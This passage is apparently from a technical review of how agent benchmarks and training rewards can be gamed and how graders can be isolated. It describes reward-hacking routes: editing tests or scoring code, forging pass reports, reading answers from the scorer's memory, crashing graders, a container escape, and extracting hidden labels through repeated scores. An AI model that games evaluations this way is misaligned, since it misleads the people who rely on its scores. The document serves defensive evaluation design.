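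Semantic adequacy has no matching attack class because Houlamy and colleagues leave weak acceptance conditions to the task's author. BenchJack's classes add the most here. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, some checks only look for the expected answer somewhere in the agent's response, so an agent can pass many tasks by listing hundreds of possible values, without tampering with the grader. Requiring a single value would prevent this. BenchJack also covers text that persuades a model judge, which none of the six attack classes explicitly includes.

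BenchJack's class for excessive permissions covers conditions that may do no harm by themselves. In AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, the component that compared answers to database questions ran with administrator rights and could control containers on the host machine, though it needed neither permission. Another flaw let the agent's answer run as code inside that component, and with these permissions the code could have taken over the whole machine.

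### What audits and collected runs have found

To test the extent of such flaws, Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks of 17 to 5,030 tasks each. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how the benchmark produces a score, search for the eight kinds of flaw, and then build an attack that aims for the highest score without solving any tasks. The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and can use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

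The tool reported 219 distinct flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack worked on less than 90% of the tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. There were fewer isolation failures than some other kinds of flaw, but they tended to affect every task, so counting flaws is a poor way to decide which to fix first.

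The scores are stronger evidence than the count of 219 flaws, because the researchers could check a score by running the attack. Many of the flaws may not give an agent a way to raise its score. When Zheng and colleagues ran BenchJack on three benchmarks with the attack stage turned off, most of its findings did not correspond to a concrete path to the reward. The near-perfect scores show what an agent could do if it tried, but they don't measure how often agents try.

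Zheng and colleagues selected 456 agent runs for detailed study from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three people independently reviewed each run, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs (69%).

This is not the rate at which agents reward hack, because the researchers kept only runs with complete records, deliberately included attacks that people had prompted agents to attempt, and counted failed attempts. If all the runs they left out had been honest, the rate across the whole collection would have been about 1%. The true rate could be far higher, but it cannot be determined from the 456 runs.

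The corpus's 314 runs contained 419 episodes of reward hacking, and agents usually did some legitimate work first. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Many episodes broke several rules in turn. In 110 episodes the first and last steps were distinct, and in 106 of those the two steps belonged to different dimensions. In the most common combination, the agent first controlled something that belonged to the grader, and the score ultimately came from an untrusted source. A flaw that looks harmless in one phase may therefore matter because of a flaw in a later one.

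The researchers also looked for the condition that made each episode possible. Among the cases they could classify, the most common was that the agent could write to files the grader relied on. They could not classify 43% of the episodes. About half of these were attempts based on a false assumption about the grader. In another fifth, the grader loaded the agent's file in a format that can execute code as it loads. The original categories did not include this flaw, which shows that even a list built from hundreds of cases can leave out a common route.

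METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported similar behaviour in the evaluator's own tests, where models exploited bugs in the scoring code and subverted the set-up of tasks. The models could say that users would not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. METR had already tested its tasks on people and AI agents to make them robust to cheating, but some newer models still cheated by changing the tests or scoring code, or by reaching an answer that the scorer used to check their work. One model read the answer from the scorer's memory while the scorer was running. These models are now more than a year old, but the episode shows that evaluators need to review their list of routes when more capable agents arrive.

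In late 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a review of its own evaluation logs. On 40 tasks from Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The counts are small and the models did not all attempt the tasks the same number of times, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Kouremetis and colleagues later found far more cheating on Cybench, but they tested newer models and counted every kind of cheating.

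CAISI's review also found agents that solved a bug-fixing task by installing a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. Outside a benchmark, this could be sensible. NIST recommends that evaluators agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. The list of routes should also record what they agree on, so that people can tell which entries are flaws.

A route can also be open without every agent using it. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, agents had to group telecom billing records by customer. Zheng and colleagues describe one agent that worked from the records and another that downloaded the correct groupings from the benchmark's public repository. Both received full marks, and the submissions did not show where the groupings came from.

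Reading the agent's transcript for signs of cheating cannot reliably replace the list. According to AISI's report on cheating, as quoted by CyberScoop, models often did not reason about cheating in their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model 40 transcripts and asked which runs contained reward hacking. It was right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so these transcripts may have been unusually misleading, but the model had no records of what reached the grader.

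Software can help draw up the list. BenchShield's automatic analysis reads a task's files before any agent runs. With five passes over each task combined, it found 77% to 100% of the complete attack paths in the corpus, depending on the benchmark. Each pass cost about $2 per task. The analysis was worse at naming the exact channel an agent had used, which it did for 43% to 78% of the steps. The researchers measured success using their own seven dimensions, which may favour their tool. The analysis could not find the sandbox service in the SkillsBench case because no task file mentions it.

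### The list for the ABS task

DeepSWE uses a separate verifier, a grader that runs its tests in a different environment from the agent's. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the verifier applies the agent's changes there before running the tests. For each phase of the original ABS task, the table lists possible routes from the agent's work to its score, rather than attacks observed on this task.

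| Phase | What the agent or its code could do | What would make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Find the tests or the reference solution | Both are public, so a copy in the environment or access to the right website is enough |
| Agent phase | Change test files, cached builds or the tools that compile the interpreter | The agent can write to the environment it works in |
| Handoff | Send altered or additional test files with the interpreter | Go keeps test files beside the source code, and the grader applies all the changes |
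| Outcome computation | Read "ace", alter a comparison or affect a later test | The interpreter runs in the same process as the expected values and the checks |
| Reward collection | Report a pass that did not happen, or benefit from a crash | The results come from a process that runs the agent's code, and the grader may not fail closed |
| Release | Learn "ace" from an error message | A failed Go test usually prints the expected value, and a later attempt might see the log |

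Semantic adequacy needs its own entry because it does not belong to any single phase. For this task, the entry is the interpreter with memorised answers, which could pass even if every other route to the score were closed.

Some of these entries describe normal work. An agent should be free to change test files while it develops the feature, and this is a problem only if the changed files are used in grading. The separate verifier doesn't use the tools the agent altered, but the entries for outcome computation still apply.

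The list also depends on how people use the task. If a benchmark operator keeps the logs private and gives each agent one attempt, the entry for release may be empty. If a developer uses the same task for training, the reward goes back to the model after every attempt, so the developer has to fill in that entry.

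## Choosing where the tests run and where the verdict is reached

Most of the routes listed for the ABS task depend on two decisions by the grader's designer: where the submission runs, and where its results become a pass or a fail. The table orders six designs roughly from weakest to strongest separation. Most of them use containers, which isolate a group of programs from the rest of a machine but share its kernel, the core of the operating system.

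| Design | Where the submission runs | Where results become a verdict | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared container | The agent's container | The same container | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Lancer |
| Separate user accounts | The agent's container | The same container, under another account | METR Task Standard |
| Scorer on the host | Usually the agent's sandbox | A program outside the sandbox | Inspect |
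| Separate verifier | A fresh container | The fresh container, or a log from it | DeepSWE, SWE-bench |
| Unprivileged worker | A fresh container, under a restricted account | The same container, under another account | Terminal-Bench, which has begun to adopt it |
| Split verification | A fresh container without the answers | A trusted program elsewhere | SplitBench |

### From a shared container to a separate judge

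Harbor is a framework for running agent tasks, and both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE use it. In the simplest arrangement, Harbor copies a task's tests into the agent's container, runs them there and writes the result to a file. If the tests arrive only after the agent has stopped, the agent cannot read them while it works. Little else is protected, because the tests run with any tools the agent replaced and alongside any process it left running. Houlamy and colleagues judge that this design prevents neither forged results nor tampering with the checks. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, also grades on the agent's machine. The advantage of grading there is that the grader can examine everything the agent did, including a running server or newly installed software.

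Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes a training setup that runs Harbor's verifier once after each attempt and uses its score as the reward. A model trained this way could learn to exploit any weakness created by where the tests run.

The METR Task Standard, a format for agent tasks that METR published in 2024, keeps the single container but runs the agent and the scoring code under different user accounts. The operating system can then stop the agent from reading or changing the scorer's files, if the task's author sets the permissions correctly. But the scorer still takes its measurements in an environment the agent has changed. If the scorer runs the ABS interpreter under its own account, the agent's code gains that account's rights.

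Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, according to the institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Its scorers also run outside, on the host machine, so an agent confined to the sandbox cannot edit them or open their files. However, Houlamy and colleagues note that when a scorer needs to run the agent's code, it typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked.

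How much this protects the verdict depends on what the scorer requests from the sandbox. If it starts the ABS tests there and accepts a report that they all passed, the verdict still relies on the agent's environment. The answer stays out of the sandbox if the scorer instead requests only the value of `"abcdef"[::2]` and compares it with "ace" on the host. Benchmark authors can write either kind of scorer in Inspect, so the protection varies between benchmarks. The host also has to process whatever the sandbox returns, and UK AISI names attacks on Inspect's own code through this channel as a possible future risk.

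A separate verifier avoids running the tests in an environment the agent has altered. Harbor (2026) introduced one on 15 May as an option for task authors. The author lists the files to hand over, and Harbor copies only those into a second sandbox, where the tests run. Replaced tools and leftover processes are not carried over, but neither is any server the agent was supposed to leave running. Harbor added the option partly for security, and also so that grading can have its own software and hardware limits and authors can install test software in advance instead of relying on a download that may fail. Prime Intellect's training framework also accepts Harbor tasks with a separate verifier, so developers can use this separation for rewards as well as benchmarks.

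The submission still runs alongside the tests, as the ABS interpreter does in DeepSWE's verifier. SWE-bench's grading software also starts from a fresh container, but it reads the verdict from the log the tests print. According to a comment in its code, a submission can print lines that look like passing test results. The software catches this only when the test command also reports an error.

In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, Harbor added the Rewardkit Worker, which runs submitted code inside the verifier's container under an account with few permissions. The grader can keep "ace" in a file that the interpreter cannot open, and the interpreter no longer has to share a process with the checks.

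This is a substantial improvement, but the answers remain in the container that runs the agent's code. An error in the file permissions or a flaw in the kernel could expose them. All of a task's tests share that container, so one can still affect another. Task authors also choose whether to use the Worker and which of its results to trust. According to the Worker's design document, a grader fails open if it relies on the submitted program's exit code, the number it returns to indicate success or failure.

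Split verification keeps the answers and the final comparison out of every environment where the agent's code runs, so even a submission that takes over its whole test environment still has to return the right values. SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, does this for tasks from existing benchmarks. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour, also compares outputs outside the containers that produce them, but it grades only that one kind of task. Split verification requires rewriting each test, because ordinary tests run the code and check the result in one step. It also does not strengthen weak acceptance conditions.

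The six designs are not strictly ordered. An Inspect scorer that compares values on the host protects the answers better than a separate verifier that loads the answers into the test program, but the values the scorer receives come from an environment the agent has altered.

### Why a separate verifier is not enough

The grader that accepted an invalid Lean proof was already a separate verifier. Zheng and colleagues report that the agent also tried to edit the stored build files, but the separation kept that edit from reaching the verifier.

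Lean source code can contain settings that switch off Lean's central check, and the submission included one. The trusted program still produced the score, and the submission arrived through the only permitted channel. The grading failed because that channel let the submission change what a pass meant.

A grader could reject any submission that contains this particular setting, but Zheng and colleagues argue that this would treat only one symptom. The grader needs to control every setting that its guarantee depends on. Split verification would not provide this by itself, because a proof has no hidden value to compare. If the test environment returned only a message that Lean had accepted the proof, a submission that controlled the environment could forge the message. The proof checker would have to run on the trusted side, with its own settings, and treat the submitted proof as data.

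In another task, the agent had to write a function that decides whether a model's answer to a maths problem matches the correct one. The verifier loaded this function and tested it on cases with known expected decisions. The submitted function read the expected decision from the memory of the program that called it. Separating the agent's environment from the verifier's could not have prevented this, because the function and the expected decision were in the same process. A split grader would send the function only the two answers to compare and keep the expected decision outside the function's process.

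Houlamy and colleagues cite two attempts to strengthen existing graders without splitting them. Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier for a set of Terminal-Bench tasks to a clean container and repeatedly hardened it against attacks. Their strongest attacker, which could read the verifier's code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the flaws that BenchJack found. After one round of repairs, BenchJack still had working attacks on Terminal-Bench and a version of SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues blamed design choices such as having the agent and grader share an environment, and concluded that such benchmarks need to be redesigned rather than patched.

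### How much each kind of isolation removes

A separate verifier still blocks many of the routes agents take. Zheng and colleagues compared how much each of six protective measures would achieve alone. For each of the 419 episodes in their corpus, drawn from 178 task packages, they asked whether the measure would have made the agent's route impossible. They counted a package as protected on one of the seven integrity dimensions only if the measure blocked every episode in that package that had used that dimension.

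| Measure, used alone | Exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Run the verifier in a separate environment | 82–95% of exposed packages on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance, and some on release and reset |
| Hide the grader's files until grading starts | Most of what a separate verifier removes on observation |
| Make task files read-only | About a third on authority |
| Run the agent under an account with few rights | Roughly half on observation and authority |
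| Restrict system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| Block outgoing network connections | 2% |

The simpler measures are worth using when a task cannot have a separate verifier. Hiding the grader's files provided most of the improvement in limiting what the agent could observe, so most leaks in the corpus were probably files left where the agent could find them. Two other measures, a fresh environment for each attempt and limits on computing resources, removed no problems.

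None of the measures improved failure handling or semantic adequacy, which depend on how the grader interprets results, not on who can reach the grader. For example, the DeepSWE grader was a separate verifier but still counted crashed tests as passes.

These percentages describe past runs. Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents with each measure in place, and an agent that finds one route closed may look for another. The 178 packages cover at most 96 distinct tasks, because some tasks appear in several versions.

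The 2% for blocking the network needs particular caution, because a benchmark with public solutions may gain far more from a block. Most attacks in Zheng and colleagues' corpus used local files, and a package still counted as exposed if the block stopped one of its episodes but not another. By contrast, Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* names finding solutions on the internet as the most common loophole its community has seen.

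### The ABS task under split verification

In SplitBench, the agent works on the ABS interpreter as usual and can run any expressions. When the agent stops, SplitBench shuts down the agent's environment and captures the submission. It compares the interpreter's repository, excluding the Go test files and the build cache, with the baseline (the original version of the environment) and lists the files that changed.

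Something the agent planted might compromise the program that reads these files. SplitBench therefore runs that program in a separate capture environment with no network access and executes nothing from the agent's workspace. A trusted component then checks the result and draws up the final list. Even if the agent took over the capture environment, it could only add files that it could have written anyway.

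SplitBench then begins the replay by copying the submission onto a fresh copy of the baseline. It builds the modified interpreter once, before any test expressions arrive, and saves the resulting environment. The original tests form four groups, which Houlamy and colleagues call cases. Each case starts from its own copy of the saved environment, which SplitBench deletes afterwards, so nothing the interpreter does in one case can affect the next.

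The trusted judging program holds 109 entries, each with an input and its expected result. For the first slicing test, the input is `"abcdef"[::2]` and the expected result is "ace". The judging program sends only the inputs for the current case, which together are called the challenge.

Inside the test environment, a small program called an adapter passes each expression to the interpreter and records the result. For `"abcdef"[::2]`, a correct interpreter produces a string with the value "ace". For a step of 0, it produces an error with a message. The adapter returns these types and values, called the observation, without checking whether they are correct. The adapter for ABS has 57 lines of Python and 244 lines of Go, none of which contains an expected answer.

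SplitBench checks that the observation has the permitted form and size before the judging program reads it. The judging program then compares each value with the hidden data. A returned string must equal the expected one, and an error message must begin with the expected text. A missing entry, a wrong value or a crash fails the case, and the submission passes only if all four cases pass.

Suppose the modified interpreter takes over the test environment and replaces the adapter. In DeepSWE's original arrangement, it could report that every test had passed. In SplitBench, there is no such report to forge. The interpreter has to return the string "ace" for an expression it has only just received, and it has no network connection to get help or pass the expression on. If the tests are thorough, the easiest way to produce all the right values is to implement slicing. SplitBench does accept the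 test program's own report for many of DeepSWE's regression tests, which check that existing features still work, but it still grades the requested feature by its values.

Only the hidden data and a random seed, a number that the operator chooses for each run, have to stay secret for this protection to work. For some tests, SplitBench uses the seed to generate random inputs, so an agent that has read the judging program still cannot predict them. The judging program, the adapters and SplitBench itself can all be public, so authors have to keep every expected answer in the data files and out of the code.

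The ABS task only partly meets this requirement, because DeepSWE's tests are public. SplitBench keeps "ace" out of the test environment, but it cannot remove the published tests from a model's training data or from a website the agent is allowed to visit. A benchmark needs unpublished test inputs to be fully protected.

Outsiders can check the judging code, and the operator can check individual verdicts. SplitBench stores the evidence from every case, and the judging program always gives the same verdict for the same evidence. If someone disputes a result, the operator can recompute it without running the agent or its code again.

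### Why a stronger sandbox does not solve this

A stronger sandbox can't replace moving the answers, because most attacks on graders don't involve breaking out. A submission that changes a recorded test result, or reads an expected value from the program that called it, is using access that the benchmark gave it. Virtual machines are generally harder to break out of than containers because each runs its own kernel. Houlamy and colleagues conclude that a virtual machine would enforce the same boundaries more reliably but wouldn't prevent these attacks. Stopping them requires changing the access policy, the set of decisions about what each environment may reach.

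The same applies to answers the agent can find while it works, such as fixes left in a project's commit history. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes this problem in SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of real software fixes. A virtual machine would protect the host from the agent, but the agent could still read the history. Terminal-Bench instead relies on review to catch agents that use solutions from the internet. It gives those attempts a score of 0 and requires a full record of every passing run.

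SplitBench's policy limits the agent to a list of allowed websites and a connection to the company that provides the model. That company may also offer file storage, where one attempt could leave notes for another, and web search, which would bypass the list of websites. By default, SplitBench therefore forwards only requests for the model's output. The agent could still find a solution if an allowed website hosts one.

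An access policy is useless if the agent can break the mechanism that enforces it. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the underlying machine. SplitBench runs on Docker, a common container system, and a similar attack there would expose the hidden data. Houlamy and colleagues assume that the isolation holds, so anyone who uses their design has to keep the container software patched or replace it with something stronger. UK AISI's guidance also treats the access policy and the isolation mechanism as separate choices. It rates isolation by the tools a model can use, the protection of the host and access to the network, and its toolkit includes virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

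### Testing two protections separately

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what happens when a developer protects only the verdict or only the data. Their agents had to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, image classification and sentence sentiment. Each agent's workspace contained the evaluation code and the held-out test data, so the agent could raise its score by changing that code or training on that data.

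One protection, trusted scoring, calculated the score with clean copies of the evaluation code from outside the workspace. The other blocked access to the test data during training. The researchers first ran a scripted attacker that tried both forms of cheating, with 120 attempts per setting for each of two language models. The results were the same for both models. The last column gives the increase in median running time when agents did the tasks without the attack script.

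| Protection | Changing the evaluation worked | Training on test data worked | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | Baseline |
| Trusted scoring | 0% | 100% | About 25–31% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Both | 0% | 0% | About 25–31% |

The scripted attacks show that neither protection can replace the other. An operator who moves only the verdict out of the agent's reach would report an accurate score for a model that had trained on the test data.

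The ordinary agents were asked to improve the score, in a prompt that did not mention cheating. They changed the evaluation in about half of their attempts, and the researchers recorded no case of them reading the test data during training. These changes corrupted the result in about half of all attempts without trusted scoring and in none with it. The researchers counted any edit to the main evaluation script as attempted tampering, so some of the edits may have been innocent, but a grader should ignore those too.

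These rates are weak evidence about current agents. The language models were TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, both small and old by 2026 standards. The attempts were also split equally between two agent designs, so most of the edits may have come from one design.

The added running time depended on what the agent did. Using both protections added only about 2% with a control agent that changed nothing. Ordinary agents triggered more rounds of evaluation, each with its own trusted checks, so the protections added much more time to their runs. The extra time is probably acceptable for a benchmark that runs occasionally, but it could slow training substantially, because a developer grades far more attempts there.

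Neither protection was complete. The block on test data worked inside the Python process that ran the training, so it could miss a file that another program opened. Keeping the test data off the machine until training has finished would be safer, because the agent's code couldn't read it during training.

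## Designing the interface between agent and grader

Even when a trusted program computes the verdict elsewhere, it has to receive something from the agent, and the agent often receives feedback. Whatever the agent sends may be designed to mislead or crash the grader, so the trusted side has to restrict and check it. The feedback may reveal hidden data, so the operator has to decide how much to give and how often.

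### What the grader accepts

The grader should take files only from the directories that the task's author has declared for the agent's work, so that it doesn't pick up tools the agent replaced elsewhere on the machine. The author has to make this scope wide enough for every solution the instructions allow, but exclude test files, as in the ABS task, and any other files that a test program loads automatically. Excluding test files explains 12 of the 18 cases in which SplitBench and an original grader disagreed about the same files. In those 12, Houlamy and colleagues found that the agent had changed the tests to fit its own code or added tests that did not compile. SplitBench ignored those files, while the original grader ran them.

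A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a link inside the scope can lead outside it. A grader that follows one might read something the agent was never meant to hand over. Refusing links can also cause problems. SplitBench rejected seven attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol on two tasks because they contained links, and Houlamy and colleagues count this as a mistake in how they had converted those tasks.

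The trusted side then lists the changed files in a manifest, with a digest of each one. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's content, and in practice it changes whenever the content does. If someone later disputes the verdict, the operator can show exactly which files the grader received. The trusted side has to write the manifest because the program that reads the agent's files cannot be trusted.

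Limits on the number of files and their total size stop a submission from filling the grader's disk or memory. Contest graders have received submissions that filled the disk, and others that produced enormous output when compiled. Size limits also have to apply to what the submission returns when it runs, including any numbers in it, because a single huge number was enough to threaten the machine in one of Houlamy and colleagues' own graders.

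SplitBench accepts a run's results only as one value in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A schema lists the permitted fields and sets a bound on each, and SplitBench checks the value against its own copy of the schema, which the submission cannot loosen. A schema helps only if the software enforces it. AgentBench declared that an answer to a database question must be a list of strings, but according to Wang and colleagues, its grader never checked this and ran some answers as Python code. Their checklist for benchmark designers requires graders to validate all agent output before processing it and forbids running agent-controlled strings as code.

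The ban on execution applies to files too. Because the trusted side holds the hidden answers, it should not import a submitted module, load a file format that can execute code, or adopt submitted settings. Even after the handoff, BenchShield keeps treating content that can execute or that contains answers as suspect until a rule has extracted the safe part or cleaned the content.

The host, the trusted machine that starts the test environments, should also assign each result to its test case. If the submission labeled its own results, it could present its result for an easy case as its result for a hard one. SplitBench reads each result directly from the environment it started for that case, so it needs no label from the submission. A missing result must count as a failure, because a submission could otherwise avoid a difficult input by leaving it out.

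For similar reasons, Houlamy and colleagues forbid graders from calculating an expected answer from anything the submission reports. If the correct output depends on the machine's time zone, and the grader reads the time zone from the test environment, a submission could report a false one and return results that match it. The grader has to set such values itself or get them from a trusted source.

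When something goes wrong in the test environment, the grader should fail closed, because the submission controls that environment and could have caused the problem. The grader in MLE-bench, a benchmark based on machine-learning competitions, instead caught every error during scoring and returned an empty score, which later code did not treat as a failure. A submission that passed the format check could therefore avoid a failing result by crashing the scoring function.

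Faults on the trusted side need separate treatment. If the container software breaks down, for example, SplitBench marks the attempt invalid, so it has no verdict and can never count as a pass. The operator should still report how many attempts were invalid. An agent that passes 60 of 100 tasks has a pass rate of 60%, but the rate rises to 75% if 20 of its failures are left out of the total. In their checklist, Wang and colleagues warn against silently dropping crashed tasks this way.

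### A minimal interface

SplitBench starts grading only after the agent has stopped, and it reports only to the operator. Some uses require an agent to submit work, learn the result and continue. Two operations are enough for this:

```
submit()
    returns  receipt, submissions_left

read_result(receipt)
    returns  "pending", "pass", "fail" or "invalid"
```

The `submit` operation takes no arguments, so the agent cannot use it to choose a file path, a test, a case label or a score. The host pauses the agent's environment while it copies the declared scope, so that background processes cannot change the files during the copy. The receipt is a random string that works only for the agent that received it, which prevents one attempt from reading another's results.

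The `read_result` operation returns one word, without error messages, logs or running times. The delay before an answer could also reveal how long the hidden tests took, but the host can prevent this by releasing results at fixed intervals. If the result is "invalid", the host should grade the saved files again instead of giving the agent another submission. Otherwise, an agent that found a way to cause host errors could get extra attempts.

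The interface has no operation for reading the grading code, fetching logs, changing an earlier submission or raising the limit on submissions. The grading code may well be public, but a tool that reads files on the trusted side could also reach the hidden data stored there. The agent does not need a password for the grader, because the service that receives its tool calls can hold one. SplitBench already handles the model provider's key this way. A relay outside the agent's environment adds the key to each request, so the agent never has a key it could use for something else.

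This interface is weaker than SplitBench's arrangement in one respect. The agent is still active while its code runs on the hidden inputs, and it then receives the verdict. It could submit code that fails on purpose whenever a hidden input has a certain property, and learn from the verdict whether one does. Cutting off the network does not prevent this. The remaining defence is to limit how much information each result contains and how many results the agent gets.

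Some agent platforms now supply a separate grader. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria the grader uses to check finished work. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the grader has its own context window, the text a model can see at one time, so that the main agent's choices do not influence it. Anthropic's *Outcomes* says the grader cannot see the agent's reasoning. The grader reports to the agent which criteria passed or failed and, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, what needs to change, and the agent then tries again. An unofficial guide, *Claude Managed Agents Outcomes*, gives a default limit of 3 rounds and a maximum of 20, and reports that the grader uses the same model as the agent.

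Giving the grader its own context should reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models judged actions from their own earlier turns. If the agent and grader are the same model, it would do less to correct a misunderstanding they share. The grader's written explanations help the agent improve a draft, but they also shape the final version, so the grader's approval is weaker evidence than a pass from a grader that has given the agent no feedback. For a benchmark score or a high-stakes acceptance decision, the operator should add a grader that has given no feedback.

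### What each kind of feedback reveals

A result with N possible values can reveal at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. The ABS tests have 109 inputs, so the number of correct outputs has 110 possible values, from 0 to 109, and can reveal at most about 6.8 bits. The table compares five kinds of feedback on this task.

| Feedback | What the agent can do with it | Most it can reveal per submission |
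|---|---|---|
| None | Rely on its own tests | 0 bits |
| Pass or fail | Decide whether to continue | 1 bit |
| Number of correct outputs | See whether a change helped | 6.8 bits |
| Result for each input | See which kinds of input fail, if it knows what they are | 109 bits |
| Written reasons | Find and understand the fault | No fixed limit; over 3,000 bits in 500 characters |

The actual amount is usually lower. If an agent expects to fail nine times out of ten, a pass/fail verdict gives it about 0.47 bits on average. The limits are still useful for planning because they hold whatever the agent submits.

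Written reasons are the most helpful feedback and the hardest to control. Besides revealing expected values, as a failed Go test does, they may include the submission's own output, and the submission can print the hidden inputs it receives. An operator who wants to explain failures can instead choose messages from a fixed list. With eight messages, such as "timed out" or "wrong error message", each result reveals at most 3 bits.

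Some feedback is safe to give because it does not depend on hidden data, such as whether the files fit the size limits or whether the interpreter compiles. SplitBench builds the interpreter before any test input arrives, so even a full build log could not contain one. The operator can also give the agent a set of public tests with detailed explanations and return only pass or fail for the hidden ones. The agent can then debug with the public tests, while the verdict still depends on tests it has not seen. The operator should put the feedback policy in writing, because software such as BenchShield can detect a forbidden release only if someone has declared what is allowed. Zheng and colleagues list logs that expose protected diagnostics and feedback that breaks the declared policy as two separate weaknesses.

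### How repeated scores give away the answers

A single score rarely reveals much, but an agent can combine many of them. Suppose the hidden data consists of 400 yes/no items and the grader returns the number of correct answers. An agent that knows nothing about the task submits sets of random answers. By chance, some sets score above 200 and others below. The agent reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 200, so that they too would score above 200. It then takes a majority vote on each item across all the sets. The combined answers are about 60% correct after 40 submissions, 66% after 100 and 79% after 400.

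These figures follow from a short calculation. Take n items and one random set of answers, and let D be the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. D is the sum of n independent terms that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. It therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √n, and for large n it is close to a normal distribution. Reversing the low-scoring sets replaces D with its absolute value, which has an average of √(2n/π). Dividing by n gives the average advantage per item:

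a = √(2/(πn))

For 400 items, a is about 0.04, which corresponds to 208 correct answers and 192 wrong ones.

Now consider the vote on one item after k submissions. It adds up k values, each +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The sum has a mean of ka and a standard deviation of about √k, and the vote is correct if the sum is positive. The probability of this is approximately

Φ(ka/√k) = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

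where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. With k = 40 and n = 400, the square root is about 0.25 and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. Only the ratio of k to n matters, so a test with ten times as many items withstands ten times as many submissions.

The agent has learned nothing that would help with new items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrated this with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. Its version discards the low-scoring sets of answers instead of reversing them, so it uses only about half the submissions. The combined answers scored increasingly well on the 4,000 labels but stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

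An honest agent can have a milder form of the same problem. If it keeps only the changes that raise its score, some of them will have helped only by chance. Coding tests are less exposed to this than yes/no items because random code almost never returns the right string, but an agent can still adjust working code to fit the inputs in the hidden tests.

Rounding the scores is not a reliable remedy, because the calculation uses only whether each score was above or below half. Blum and Hardt prove that their version still works if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 400 items. A pass/fail verdict with a pass mark of 50% offers no protection either, since it still shows whether each score was above or below half. With a pass mark of 90%, a random set of answers would need 360 correct, which is 16 standard deviations above the average, so every submission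 would fail and the agent would learn practically nothing. A pass/fail verdict therefore reveals the most when the agent's score is close to the pass mark.

### Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of submissions. With 400 items and exact scores, combining the answers from ten submissions gives only about 55% accuracy. The limit has to apply to the total submissions from everyone who can share results. If an operator allows ten submissions per attempt but runs 40 attempts whose agents can share results, the agents have 400 submissions between them.

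Pass/fail verdicts allow a stronger guarantee, which follows from an argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). If k bits are enough to describe all the answers someone has received, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and adapting to the answers can multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2ᵏ. An agent that stops at its first pass has only one possible history until then, a series of failures, so the verdicts have not helped it adapt to the particular tests. If the hidden tests are a random sample and each wrong submission has at most a 1% chance of passing them, the chance that any of 20 wrong submissions passes is at most 20%. If the agent instead receives the number of correct outputs, there could be about 6 × 10³⁸ histories before the twentieth submission, which is too many for the argument to guarantee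 anything.

A 20% chance may still be too high. The operator can reduce it by allowing fewer submissions or by writing tests that a wrong submission is less likely to pass.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is for leaderboards that need to show scores. If a submission beats the participant's best score so far by more than a set margin, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of 5 points and a best score of 60%, a submission that gets 63% is shown as 60%, and one that gets 67% is shown as 65%. With that margin, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, and between rises the participant learns only that the latest submission was not clearly better. Far fewer sequences of feedback are therefore possible than with ordinary scores.

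The guarantee covers the best score on the leaderboard, not every submission's score. With high probability, that score differs from the best true accuracy so far, measured on the whole population that the test items come from, by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under ordinary scoring, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The number of submissions, k, matters much less with the Ladder because the error bound depends on it only through a logarithm.

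This guarantee is too weak to be useful for small tests. With 400 items, 400 submissions, 95% confidence and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's full formula guarantees only that the error is below about 47 percentage points. With 100,000 items, the limit is about 7 points. These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder did much better in their experiments. Its error was small under the attack with random labels. On 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the platform Kaggle, it hardly changed the ranking, though little overfitting had occurred there.

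The Ladder hides small improvements. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets its own margin at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. For two unrelated sets of answers to 400 yes/no items, that is about 3.5 points. An agent that makes a real improvement of 2 points could see no change in its score and abandon a good idea.

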